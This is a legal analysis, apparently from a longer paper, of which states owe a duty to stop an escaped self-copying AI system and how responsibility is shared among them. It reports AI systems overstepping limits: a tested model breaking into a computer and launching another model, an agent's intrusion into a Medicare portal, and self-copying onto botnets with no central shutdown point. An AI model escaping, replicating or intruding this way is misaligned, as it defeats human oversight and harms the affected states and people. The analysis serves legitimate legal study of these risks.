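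This silence is weak evidence that no duty exists. The United States and Britain both doubt that there is a binding rule, so they would have undermined their own position by accusing Russia of breaking it. They also did not need to accuse Russia, because a government can usually freeze a foreign company's assets under its own law without showing that the company's state acted unlawfully.

If State F knows that the copy is on its territory, can remove it and refuses, the territorial rule clearly applies to F, but D lacks a way to make F comply. Sanctions might deter a hosting company that wants to be paid and prevent the copy from paying for more servers through ordinary banks. They would have no effect on a copy running on machines whose owners don't know about it.

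### Data embassies

A government may also agree that another state's law will apply to servers on its territory. Luxembourg and Estonia made the first such agreement in 2017, which lets Estonia keep backups of important state databases in a data centre in Luxembourg. The premises are inviolable, so Luxembourg's officials may not enter without Estonia's consent, and they cannot search or seize the equipment. Monaco signed a similar agreement with Luxembourg in 2021. People call these arrangements "data embassies", although they are not diplomatic missions and the ground remains part of Luxembourg.

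Both precedents store a foreign government's own data. In April 2025, Saudi Arabia's communications regulator published for comment a draft Global AI Hub Law that went much further. It provided for three kinds of hub. In the first, a foreign government would have a data centre for its own use. In the second, a company would operate a data centre under a foreign government's law, by agreement with Saudi Arabia. In the third, a Saudi provider would host private customers' data, and the law of a designated foreign state would apply to that data.

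Suppose the copy rents computing power in a hub of the second kind. The territorial state has promised to keep its inspectors out, and the "guest" state, whose law applies, has no police there. D complains to both, and each can refer D to the other.

The International Law Commission's articles give priority to territory, which favors the state where the hub is located. But the exception for foreign ships in coastal waters fits a data embassy much better than it fits ordinary rented servers, because the territorial state has limited power over the embassy. The guest state has the legal authority, so the activity may be under the guest state's jurisdiction even though it happens abroad.

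The comparison is imperfect because the law of the sea imposes the limits on a coastal state, whereas a state that hosts a data embassy has chosen to give up its powers and usually expects to profit. The host should not be able to use a contract with one government to escape a duty to another. It could have reserved a right to enter in an emergency, and it may still control the cables and electricity supply outside the building.

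The most defensible view is that both states have a duty. The guest state must order the operator to stop the copy. The territorial state must pass on D's complaint, press for action and cut the connection if its agreement allows. It is unclear whether the territorial state must break the agreement if the guest state does nothing, because its duty to prevent harm would then conflict with its duty to keep the agreement. The parties could avoid this conflict by specifying in the agreement who will act in an emergency and how quickly.

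The risk is small for Estonia's backups because a competent government manages them for itself. It is greater for commercial hubs that compete for AI developers, since a hub might attract business because neither government inspects it.

### A system with no single location

In *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, Chesterman (2021) warned that it might be impossible to link a harmful AI system to any particular jurisdiction. He noted that cybersecurity already had this problem, and thought that AI's speed, autonomy and opacity would make it worse.

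A self-copying AI system could spread to a botnet, a network of hijacked devices that are often cheap and poorly secured. Kimwolf, a botnet discovered in 2025, included more than 1.8 million Android devices, according to Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns*. Anthropic showed that 15 inexpensive Android television boxes could together run a relatively large model, though slowly. It believes a self-copying system on such devices would be hard to stop because "there's no centralized point to shut off".

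Police have shut down ordinary botnets by finding the central server that controls them. In 2019 the French gendarmerie took over the Retadup botnet's control server and used it to make the malware delete itself from more than 850,000 computers, most of them in Latin America. The server was in France, and controlling it was enough to clean up computers in other countries. An AI system that makes its own decisions on each group of devices would not need such a server.

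A single running system could also be spread across several countries. Suppose a model is split among fifteen computers, five in each of three countries. No country has a complete copy, and what happens on its five computers might be harmless without the other ten. Each government could argue that the activity causing the damage did not take place on its territory.

That argument should fail if the boxes contribute to an attack that the government knows about. The territorial rule concerns the use of a state's territory for harmful acts, and a state can let its territory be used for part of such an act. The practical problem is much larger, because D would have to notify every country involved, and each would have to find a few televisions in private homes. A reasonable government might only ask internet companies to warn their customers.

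Device makers may have more practical power than any of these governments, because some of them can send a software update to every device they have sold. Their home states could order them to send one. But the makers of the cheapest devices often stop supplying updates soon after the sale or never supply any.

Small providers create a similar difficulty to household devices. A copy might rent a little computing power from each of forty companies, under a different name each time. Each company would see only one unremarkable customer, whereas a large cloud company can compare accounts across many regions. Stauffacher (2026) argues more broadly in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* that oversight based on computing power relies on there being a few identifiable centres, which becomes less true as capable models move to smaller devices.

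### What remains for the home state

State A's residual duty to warn and help after the copy has left may partly fill these gaps. The duty is most useful when the receiving state does not know about the copy or lacks the skill to remove it, and much less useful when F refuses to act. If the copy runs on household devices, A can offer little beyond advice on how to recognise it.

State A could not lawfully fulfil a duty to stop the copy wherever it went, because it may not act on other states' territory without their consent. Holding A liable for the damage anyway would require a rule like the one space law applies to launching states.

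It may also be unclear which state is A. In Palisade's test, an American company's model broke into the computer and then started Qwen, a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba. If that happened outside a laboratory, the United States would be the home state of the developer whose agent caused the escape, and China the home state of the developer whose model kept running. American officials could examine how the agent got out, and Chinese officials could ask Alibaba how best to recognise Qwen, but neither could get all the information they needed from their own country's company.

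The problem grows if someone in a third country has retrained the open model before the agent installs it, because the original developer may not know that version exists. A residual duty works best for a model that one company has kept private, as in the running example, but the published tests have not shown that kind of model escaping.

### Scarce servers and smaller models

Havens may matter less if an escaped system needs rare equipment. A system that needed hundreds of AI chips would have few places to hide, since the large cloud companies offer these chips in only about 33 countries. The host state, or the state where the cloud company has its head office, would probably be rich and have a competent government.

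This is a good reply for the largest models. A stolen one-terabyte file is slow to move and expensive to run, and somebody would notice that the chips were in use. A and D would also find it easier to persuade a few governments than a hundred.

The reply is already weak for smaller models. Qwen3.6-27B matched GPT-5.4's success rate in the Palisade test while running on a single chip. At one byte per parameter, its weights take up about 27 gigabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in under four minutes. O'Reilly's point about noisy transfers still applies inside a well-run company, but many networks are unmonitored.

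Small models also have limits. The Korea Times reports that a system on weak hardware might need days for parts of the copying process, which would give defenders time to respond. The tests measured whether a model could copy itself, but not whether it could then disable a water utility. For now, the systems that could do the most damage seem to have the fewest machines on which they could run unnoticed. Governments should not rely on this for long, because small models have repeatedly caught up with the larger models of a year or two before.

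Scarcity is also weak evidence of a government's attitude. A state with plenty of AI chips may refuse to help a rival, and D would have little hope of forcing it to.

### Acting without the host's consent

If no state will or can stop the copy, D may want to stop it itself. Some governments claim a right to use force on another state's territory against a non-state group that has carried out an armed attack, if that state is "unwilling or unable" to deal with the group. Terranova, in *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies*, finds this reasoning, expressed or implied, in South Africa's account of its actions in Zambia in 1980, Israel's in Lebanon in 1981 and Turkey's in Iraq in 1996. The United States relied on it for the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden in Pakistan and for air strikes in Syria from 2014.

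The doctrine's legal status is contested. The UN Charter forbids force between states, with an exception for self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and it does not mention unwilling or unable hosts. In the 2005 case about the rebels in Zaire, the International Court of Justice rejected Uganda's claim of self-defence because the rebels' attacks were not attributable to the Congolese state. The court left open whether large-scale attacks by irregular forces could ever justify force in self-defence. Mexico and Brazil, among other governments, have publicly questioned the doctrine.

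Even if the doctrine is sound, it fits AI badly. Self-defence requires an armed attack, and Terranova gives examples that most people would accept, including cyber operations that kill or seriously injure people or significantly damage property. The failure of a water utility might qualify if people died, but the Medicare intrusion would have fallen far short. It is also unclear whether an armed attack requires an attacker. In the Oil Platforms case of 2003, the Court gave weight to the lack of proof that Iran had aimed particular mines and missiles at the United States. A copy that nobody directs may have no target in this sense.

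Terranova objects mainly on grounds of sovereignty. She expects criminals and armed groups to use AI in attacks that the poorest countries cannot stop, and under the doctrine each failure would give stronger states a reason to use force there. A country could lose its protection from foreign force because it lacked computer specialists. She would remove "unable" from the doctrine, so that only a state's unwillingness to stop attacks could justify force without its consent.

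That change would protect State E, which has tried and failed, while leaving F open to attack. But F may be a powerful state that D would never dare to attack, as the treatment of Russia's ransomware gangs suggests. The "unable" part of the doctrine matters most because it is the part strong states can use. Removing it would leave D without a military remedy while its utility was down, but D would seldom have the means to use one.

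Force against servers also harms people uninvolved in the dispute. Stauffacher describes attacks on large data centres in the Gulf during hostilities in June 2026. The attackers justified them on the grounds that the centres supported military operations. The outages spread to banking, transport and logistics in neighbouring states that had no part in the conflict.

D would usually do better to delete the copy remotely. Lawyers disagree about whether this needs justification. According to Just Security, the US Department of Defense, like Britain, doubts that sovereignty generally prohibits cyber operations in another state without its consent. On that view, D could enter a server in C and remove the copy, provided it broke no other rule. Most governments that have taken a position treat sovereignty as a rule in its own right, so under their view D would need a justification.

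The excuse would depend on what the host had done. D could take a proportionate countermeasure against F, which has broken its duty, but not against E, which has broken none. In E's case, D could try to plead necessity, which excuses an otherwise unlawful act if it is the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger and does not seriously harm an essential interest of the other state. A water supply is probably an essential interest. But the plea would fail if D could have disconnected the utility from the internet instead, or if deleting the copy risked shutting down E's hospitals.

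States can avoid much of this argument by agreeing in advance. Under a 2004 agreement, the United States can ask Liberia, which has one of the world's largest ship registries, for permission to board a Liberian ship suspected of carrying weapons of mass destruction. If Liberia does not answer within two hours, the United States may assume consent. A small country with few AI specialists could give its partners similar permission to remove a copy from its servers, and set conditions for what they may touch.

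## When several states owe the duty at once

While the developer's system runs on rented servers, State A has jurisdiction over the developer, and State B over the building that houses the servers. Both may owe State D a duty of care at the same time, and so may another state if the cloud company has its head office there. Once a copy of the system is running in State C, C owes the duty too, and A remains responsible for any earlier neglect.

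One state's duty does not, in principle, cancel another's, and the International Law Commission expected each state with concurrent jurisdiction to comply. Similarly, in the Corfu Channel case, Yugoslavia appears to have laid the mines, but nobody suggested that this reduced Albania's responsibility for failing to warn the British ships. The Court awarded Britain the full £843,947 it had claimed from Albania.

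The table applies the three tests to each stage of the example. "Control" here means the practical power to stop the system, either directly or through a company the state can command.

| Stage | State A (home) | State B (host) | State C (receiving) | Cloud company's home state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on the developer's own machines in A | Territory, jurisdiction, control | None | None | None |
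| Authorized running in B | Jurisdiction over the developer; control through it; territory if staff direct the system from A | Territory, jurisdiction, control | None | Jurisdiction over the cloud company; control through it |
| Escape from the servers in B | Jurisdiction over the developer; control only if it notices in time | Territory, jurisdiction; control only if someone notices in time | Territory, once the copy arrives | Jurisdiction over the cloud company; control only if it notices in time |
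| Running in C | Jurisdiction over the developer, but no control of the copy | None | Territory, jurisdiction; control once someone finds the machines | Jurisdiction and control, if the copy is on that company's servers |

A state can meet a test without having broken a duty, because D must still show what the state knew and what it failed to do. The entries for jurisdiction over a company working abroad also depend on the disputed claim that a power to regulate implies a duty to regulate. With those reservations, the overlap is greatest while the system is running with authorization, when any one of three governments could stop it with a single order.

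### One wrongful act or several

Article 47 of the United Nations' *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) applies when several states are responsible for the same wrongful act. The injured state may hold each of them responsible, but it may not recover more than its total loss. A state that pays may still have a claim against the others.

Such cases usually involve a joint operation. Australia, New Zealand and Britain shared the administration of Nauru, a Pacific island where phosphate mining ruined much of the land. Their joint authority had no legal personality, so its acts counted as the acts of all three. Nauru sued only Australia, which agreed to pay an amount equal to the whole claim, and the other two governments later contributed. An AI case would look similar if A and B set up a joint institute whose staff released a test agent on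 D's water utility.

The running example is different because no two governments acted together. A may have set no security rules for model weights. B may have ignored a report that the agent was probing outside networks, and C may have left D's complaint unanswered. Each state would have broken its own duty through its own officials' omission. The Commission gave the example of several states that separately discharge pollutants into one river, and it would judge each state by its own conduct and obligations.

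Separate breaches are also more likely because each state must make its own effort to prevent harm, so A can comply while C does not. *Guiding Principles on Shared Responsibility in International Law* (Nollkaemper, d'Aspremont and colleagues, 2020) contrasts this duty with a common target, such as the promise by the European Union, its member states and Iceland to cut their combined emissions by 20 per cent by 2020. If the group misses such a target, every member breaches the obligation, however hard it tried.

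Nollkaemper and Jacobs write that two ideas dominate this field. Independent responsibility means that a state answers only for its own conduct, and exclusive responsibility means that any given conduct is attributed to only one state. D needs only independent responsibility to bring separate claims against A, B and C. It is harder to decide how much each of them must pay when their failures led to the same broken utility.

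### The Guiding Principles on Shared Responsibility

The Commission left that problem mostly open. Article 47 neither recognizes nor excludes a general rule of joint liability, and it does not cover separate wrongful acts that cause the same damage. Space law makes launching states jointly liable, but only because a treaty provides for it. A group of international lawyers drafted the Guiding Principles to address the questions the Commission left open.

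Under the Principles, states share responsibility when each has committed a wrongful act and together they have contributed to an "indivisible injury", one that can't be divided according to which state caused which part. If A's lax security let the copy out and C's inaction let it keep attacking, D has one injury with two causes. If instead the copy in C stops D's pumps on Monday and another copy in E corrupts the billing records on Wednesday, D has two injuries and can trace each to its source.

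Nollkaemper and colleagues call such causes cumulative when they produce the injury only in combination, and concurrent when each would have been enough alone. One of their examples of concurrent causes is a boat that left for Italy in 2011 with 72 people on board, ran out of fuel and washed up 16 days later with 11 survivors. Italy and Malta both had vessels in the area and received distress signals. The example fits the cumulative category better, because a rescue by either state would have saved lives, so the deaths required both failures. This helps D because, when either of two governments could have shut down the copy, D can say of each that its action would have prevented the damage.

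Failures can also be truly concurrent. Suppose one gang steals the weights from the developer's office in A, another steals them from the servers in B, and both stolen copies attack the utility at once. A and B can each argue that the pumps would have stopped anyway. Nollkaemper and colleagues would hold both states responsible, because a state should not escape responsibility just by showing that another state's failure would have caused the harm by itself.

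Principle 10, which has the greatest practical effect, requires every state that shares responsibility to make full reparation unless its contribution was negligible. D could collect the whole sum from A, and A could then seek a share from C. This would spare D from suing a government that has no money or refuses to appear.

Practice gives this rule mixed support. In Rantsev (2010), the European Court of Human Rights found that Cyprus and Russia had each broken different obligations in a case about a young Russian woman, probably a victim of trafficking, who died in Cyprus. Their position closely resembles that of A and C, and Nollkaemper and colleagues cite the case as an example of shared responsibility. But the Court ordered Cyprus to pay her father €40,000 and Russia to pay him €2,000 for his suffering, rather than ordering either state to pay for everything.

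Dutch courts took another approach in a case about Srebrenica, where Dutch peacekeepers did not let some 350 men stay in a United Nations compound and Bosnian Serb forces then killed them. The trial court held the Netherlands fully responsible. The appeal court reduced this to 30 per cent of the loss, its estimate of the chance that the men would otherwise have survived, and the Supreme Court to 10 per cent. The courts relied on Dutch rules that have no equivalent in international law. In the Bosnia Genocide case, the International Court of Justice ordered no compensation for Serbia's failure to prevent the massacre, because it was not sufficiently certain that Serbia could have averted it.

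The amount State A owes would depend heavily on which of these approaches applied. Suppose proper security would have had a one-in-three chance of stopping the copy from escaping. A would pay a third of D's loss under the Dutch approach and might pay nothing under the approach in Bosnia Genocide. Under Principle 10, it could owe the full amount if a court accepted that its failure contributed to the damage.

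Nollkaemper and colleagues present the Principles as an interpretation of existing law, but they do not distinguish settled rules from new ones. A government asked to pay the full amount will insist on that distinction. The *European Journal of International Law* (EJIL, 2020) published the Principles and, later that year, responses from critics. In *On the Benefit of Reinventing the Wheel*, Gasbarri (2020) objected that the Principles make the subject more complex, particularly in their treatment of a single wrongful act. In *The articles on state responsibility and the guiding principles of shared responsibility*, Chimni (2020) criticized their limitations from the perspective of third-world approaches to international law, a school that examines how legal rules affect poorer and formerly colonized countries.

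That standpoint raises a worry about Principle 10. If C is poor and made one serious mistake after D's complaint, it could owe the same full sum as A, whose company built the system and profited from it. C's right to recover part of the money from A would be worth little if no court had jurisdiction over A. The danger is smaller if the duty required less of C, because a state that took reasonable care has committed no wrongful act and so shares no responsibility.

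### What the duty asks of rich and poor states

Britain and the United States disagreed about how much diligence a state owes in the Alabama arbitration, over warships that Britain had let the Confederacy obtain during the American Civil War. The United States wanted diligence to match the importance of the matter and "the dignity and strength of the power which is to exercise it". Britain proposed the care that governments ordinarily use in their domestic affairs. The arbitrators seemed to prefer the American definition.

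The International Law Commission adopted a similar position in 2001. It measured due diligence by the conduct expected of "a good Government" and treated a state's economic level as one factor. But poverty does not release a state from the duty, and every government must at least be vigilant, use the infrastructure it has and monitor hazardous activities on its territory. The required care also rises with the danger and size of the operation.

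Besson treats capacity, knowledge and control over the source as separate variables, and in the example they are divided between states. A knows most about the system, while C has physical power over the machines. A might therefore have to employ specialists who can test models, inspect the developer's security and require it to report escapes within hours. C might need only an official who answers foreign complaints, a law that lets the official order a server offline, and a willingness to accept help, but it would still breach its duty if it ignored these requirements.

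It seems fair to ask more of A, because A taxes the developer and employs its engineers, while C gained nothing from the copy's arrival. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, states accepted that environmental standards suited to some countries may impose unwarranted costs on others, especially developing ones. If the law required every country with a data centre to have an AI inspectorate, many would be in breach from the start and would still lack inspectors. In the Commission's 2026 debate, Oyarzábal argued that each state's ability should count, and that international cooperation should help states that cannot meet the duty alone.

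The main objection to a lighter duty is that it rewards weak regulation. A government that never hires an AI specialist can use its lack of expertise as an excuse, and developers who dislike supervision will have a reason to operate there. The Seabed Disputes Chamber refused to give developing states a generally lighter duty for the same reason. Tran expects unequal national capacity to make cross-border AI harm more frequent and more severe. Oyarzábal also wanted to avoid "a complete relativization" of the standard.

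Much of the objection no longer applies if courts measure a state's means by what it could reasonably afford, not by what it has chosen to build. A wealthy country that attracts AI companies but creates no regulator has the means to regulate them and has decided not to. A poor country that invites a large AI data centre takes on a greater duty because the operation is larger. It could make the operator pay for inspections, since the Commission expected operators to bear the costs of prevention. The lighter duty would then mainly help a state like C that did not invite the system and cannot afford specialists. D would still have less protection from such a state, which is a reason to demand more from A before the system escapes.

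### Three ways to order the duties

If several governments have a duty, each may wait for another to act. D's officials also need to know whom to call first. The law could arrange the duties by location, by time or by capacity.

Under a host-first rule, the state where the system is running must deal with it, and the developer's home state must step in only if the host cannot or will not act. *Corfu Channel* and the Commission's preference for territorial jurisdiction both support putting the host first. The 2015 fisheries opinion also put the coastal state first, but it did not let flag states wait for the coastal state to fail. Making the home state's duty depend on the host's failure is therefore a proposal, not existing law.

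One proposal divides the duty by time. State A, the home state, must make the developer test and secure the system before release, and the host state must act once someone tells it about a danger. The prevention articles support the earlier duty by requiring authorization and a risk assessment, although those provisions could equally apply to B for the run on its territory. The United Nations experts' formula about notice in good faith supports the later duty, but only as a voluntary norm. The two duties also overlap. The Commission described the duty to identify risks as continuing, so A must keep supervising after release, and a host that should already have known of the danger must act without waiting for notice.

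One approach is to assign the duty to every state according to its capacity, so that each government does what its knowledge and means allow and the most capable must do the most. Existing law supports using capacity to measure how much care a state owes once it has a link to the danger. *Bosnia Genocide* also supports this use, since it considered the capacity to influence others, although a treaty already bound Serbia. Using capacity to decide *which* states have a duty is a proposal rather than existing law. The Commission encouraged other states to help if they could but did not legally require them to.

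### An agent run at home that acts abroad

Suppose the developer runs its agent on its own servers in State A, and the agent breaks into a ministry's computers in State D. The Medicare intrusion may have been such a case, though nobody has said publicly where OpenAI's model was running.

Under the host-first approach, A is both host and home state, so it has no other government to wait for and must act at once. Assigning the duty by capacity gives the same answer, because A can order the developer to stop. But A could also argue from capacity that D, which may be a rich country, could have protected its own computers better. If D was negligent, the ordinary rules on reparation may reduce D's compensation, but they do not excuse A's failure to supervise the developer.

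The release-and-notice approach works less well here. OpenAI had not released the model that entered the Medicare portal, so the early duty would still have applied. But if the company had released it the day before the intrusion, a strict handover would have left the United States with no duty to act until someone gave notice. OpenAI took 84 days to tell Australia about the intrusion. The handover makes sense only if A must keep supervising its developers after release and require them to look for intrusions.

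### A copy in an unwilling state

Suppose the copy has reached State F, whose government knows where it is and refuses to remove it. All three approaches require F to act, but they differ on what D can expect from other states.

Under the host-first approach, A's reserve duty begins when F refuses to act, which is when A can do least. The approach would have worked better if A's duty had begun at the design stage, but then it would not have been a reserve duty. D would also lose time proving that F was unwilling and not just slow.

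Under the release-and-notice approach, A remains responsible for poor security before the escape, whatever F does later. If A took proper care, however, D has a claim only against F. Principle 9 of the Guiding Principles would go further and require each responsible state to ensure that the others end their wrongful conduct. A could press F and offer help, but it has no lawful way to ensure that F complies.

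Only the capacity approach brings in states with other kinds of influence. The cloud company's home state could order the company to suspend the account. A neighbour that supplies F's data centre with electricity could cut the supply, as Thailand did to the fraud compounds in Myanmar. This approach is the most useful of the three for D when the host refuses. It is also the vaguest, because a dozen governments might have some influence and each could say that another had more.

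A workable arrangement could use time to decide who acts first and capacity to decide how much each state must do. A would owe care from the start of development, F would have to act as soon as it knew or should have known, and neither duty would end when the other began. States whose only link to the system is their influence could help but would not be in breach if they didn't. This arrangement stays closest to the existing materials, but no treaty or court has adopted it as a whole.

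### When a responsible state is absent from court

Even if D can show that several states broke their duties, it may not be able to bring all of them before the International Court of Justice, which can decide a case only against states that have consented. Under the Monetary Gold rule, one state's absence can also prevent the Court from judging another.

The rule comes from a 1954 case about gold that belonged to Albania's national bank and that German forces had taken from Rome in 1943. Britain, France and the United States held the gold after the war and planned to give it to Britain towards the damages Albania owed it from the Corfu Channel case. Italy also claimed the gold, arguing that Albania had wrongly nationalized the bank without compensating its Italian owners. The Court could not uphold Italy's claim without first finding that Albania had wronged Italy, and it declined to decide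 the claim because Albania had not agreed to take part.

The Court applied the rule again in 1995, when Portugal sued Australia over a treaty with Indonesia on oil beneath the sea near East Timor. The Court could not judge Australia without first deciding whether Indonesia was in East Timor lawfully, and Indonesia was not a party. But in Nauru's case, the claim against Australia could proceed without Britain and New Zealand. A finding against Australia might have had implications for the other two, but the Court did not need to rule on their responsibility first.

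D therefore has a better chance with a claim that does not depend on F's responsibility. If D sues A for failing to require security at the developer's offices, the Court can decide without judging F. A may reply that F could have stopped the copy, but the Court would still not need to rule on F's responsibility. It decided Corfu Channel although Yugoslavia was not a party. The rule would probably block a claim that A knowingly helped F to shelter the copy, because such help is unlawful only if F itself acted unlawfully.

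The host-first approach has a serious weakness. If A's reserve duty begins only when F breaks its own duty, the Court must find F in breach before it can consider A, and F can block that finding by staying out of the case. A treaty could avoid the problem by tying the start of A's duty to a plain fact, such as the copy still running two days after D notified F.

In *Unravelling a Paradox of Shared Responsibility*, Nollkaemper describes how the rules of responsibility increasingly allow for several responsible parties while international courts become less suited to such cases. For AI, consent may be an even greater obstacle than Monetary Gold. Neither the United States nor China accepts the Court's general jurisdiction, so D would need a special agreement or a treaty that sends the dispute there. The General Assembly could ask for an advisory opinion without any state's consent, as it did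 on climate change, but the opinion would not award D any money for its water utility.
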